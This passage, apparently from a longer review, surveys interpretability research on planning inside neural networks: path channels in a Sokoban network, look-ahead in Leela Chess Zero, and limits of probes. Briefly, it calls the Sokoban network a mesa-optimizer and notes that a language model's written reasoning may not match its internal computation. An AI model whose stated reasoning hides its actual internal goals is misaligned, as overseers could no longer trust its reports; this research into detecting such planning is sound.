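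Bush and colleagues also changed the walls partway through a level. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another route in all five published examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in only three of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for improvements. In Balloch's terms, the network coped better with barriers than with shortcuts, much like the agent that never discovered the lava had become safe.

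Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the procedure on larger boards. The network's final stage fits only 10-by-10 boards, so they replaced it with simple probes that read the next move from the rest of the network. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however much computing time it had.

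### Inside the procedure

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of this from the network's weights and shows that the plan can be read without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number at a square generally means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

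The network builds a route by first marking squares next to boxes and targets. Learned weights then copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner. A wall adds a negative number, which travels back along the route and erases it, so an alternative can replace it. If two routes lead away from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

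Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. The researchers also found the main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

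They also used the mechanism to help the network plan longer routes. Multiplying the route-lengthening weights by 1.4 helped to stabilise long routes, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level. At least in that level, the agent had been limited by plans that weakened with distance, not by a failure to learn how boxes move.

### Does the Sokoban network really search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network they studied did not search internally. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or estimated the value of each. The levels where extra time helped were also not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most states.

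The later paper shows that the network does hold alternatives and choose between them, although these are pieces of routes rather than complete solutions. In a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right and the other right and then down, both were active at first. Within two moves, the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

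On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues say that they have found a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the numbers in the path channels also roughly measure value, since targets make them positive and obstacles make them negative. But these numbers do not measure a route's length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because it connects to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

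The procedure seems close enough to count as search, but it is less clear whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' full definition, which also requires the network to represent an objective internally. Here, part of the objective exists only in the timing of the computation.

### Looking ahead in chess

In the chess studies, researchers examined the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that normally combines the network with tree search. They ran the network without the search, so it chose each move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token, much as a language model processes words.

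Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that the Leela network looks ahead to the third move, which the player makes after their own first move and the opponent's reply. They used about 22,000 puzzles that Leela could solve but that were difficult for weaker networks.

One of their methods was activation patching. The researchers slightly alter a position so that a different move becomes best, and they record the network's activations. They then run the network on the original position but replace the activations at one square with those from the altered position. If the network becomes less confident in the right move, that square held information that mattered to the choice. The measure is the fall in log odds, where $p$ is the probability of the right move before the replacement and $p'$ is its probability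 afterwards:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.73 would take a move from 80% to about 66%.

Jenner and colleagues found that the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. They also identified an attention head (a part of a transformer that passes information between positions) that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. A simple probe predicted the best third move with 92% accuracy.

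### Further ahead, in some positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move often affected the network's choice. The seventh was near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe could predict it only poorly from the trained network, though better than from an untrained one.

The results depended on the type of position. A future move mattered most when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved somewhere else. It mattered much less when it landed on the square the opponent had just entered. The attention head described by Jenner and colleagues was most important in the first type of position, especially when checkmate was near. It responded to the same pattern at several depths, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism instead of learning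 a separate rule for each move.

Cruz also found some evidence that the network compares alternatives. He selected 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the value of a first move depended partly on what it led to.

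The opponent's replies are harder to fit into this account. Probes could find them in the activations, but patching the square of a reply had no significant direct effect when no other move used that square. A player who looks ahead in the ordinary sense has to consider the opponent's replies. The network may use information about them in a way that patching misses, or it may recognise common tactical patterns without simulating the exchange. Cruz says he cannot tell real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

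A network may also look ahead and then choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network ends up giving the right move little probability. The aim is to find out whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is then overruled. The paper's subtitle gives the answer as "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", where priors are tendencies acquired in training.

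### What probes can miss or invent

Probes can find information that the network hardly uses. In the 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the agent's movements, and it scored 72.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But editing the activations through this probe changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if any of the alternative directions counted.

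That seems to contradict the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues reported when they changed the agent's path. But Bush and colleagues used handmade levels with two clear routes, whereas the 2024 study edited single moves in difficult levels. The 2025 Sokoban paper adds that the channels for the agent's movement matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Its direct edits to those channels worked in 53.2% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had mixed channels that control behaviour with others that are only correlated with it.

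Both games also suit planning unusually well, because the player can see the whole board and the rules never change. Sokoban even has obvious places to start and end a plan. The blocked routes and missing agent were new to the Sokoban network, but a push still had its usual effect. What the network has learned about pushes is fixed in its weights, so if boxes began to slide two squares at a time, it would presumably still plan for one and face the same problem as a robot at the reversed tap.

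### Did varied training produce the planning?

The Sokoban results show that reward alone can produce something like search in a network trained on many instances. They don't show whether the variety of instances caused it, because the networks that Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues examined were trained on the full set of 900,000 levels, and there is no network trained on only a few levels for comparison.

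Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 and 10,000 levels. With 10,000, the three-layer DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. Applying the probes and edits to networks trained on each number of levels would test the 2019 argument much more directly. If the argument is right, networks trained on fewer levels should rely more on memorised routes, and extra computation should help them less.

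The network's design also matters. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, gained nothing from extra time on Sokoban, so varied levels were not enough to produce this sign of planning in every network. But planning does not seem to require DRC's design, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a ResNet, which has no memory from one move to the next.

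In the 2024 study, most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After about 200 million, the benefit plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The decline is consistent with the budget model, in which more training shifts the balance from search towards tuning. But Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network got better at judging when to think. If so, it needed less forced waiting but was not necessarily planning less.

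### Language models and robots

This is harder to establish in a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues note that earlier studies, including some of language models stacking blocks, often identified how a network represents the current state or particular concepts, but not how it represents the plan. Researchers have traced parts of the computation in much larger models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the 2025 Sokoban paper, those explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an explanation based on the weights applies to every input. The paper treats it as unresolved whether modern AI agents optimise a goal internally, even though they appear to reason.

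As with the driving models, a language model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation, so reading that reasoning can't replace examining the network.

For a robot policy, it is not obvious what to look for. In Sokoban, a researcher can list every square and every direction in which a box might leave it, then train a probe to detect each possibility. There is no such short list for a robot reaching for a cup. If a probe for "grasp the handle" detected nothing, the robot might have no plan, or it might represent the plan in terms nobody thought to test.
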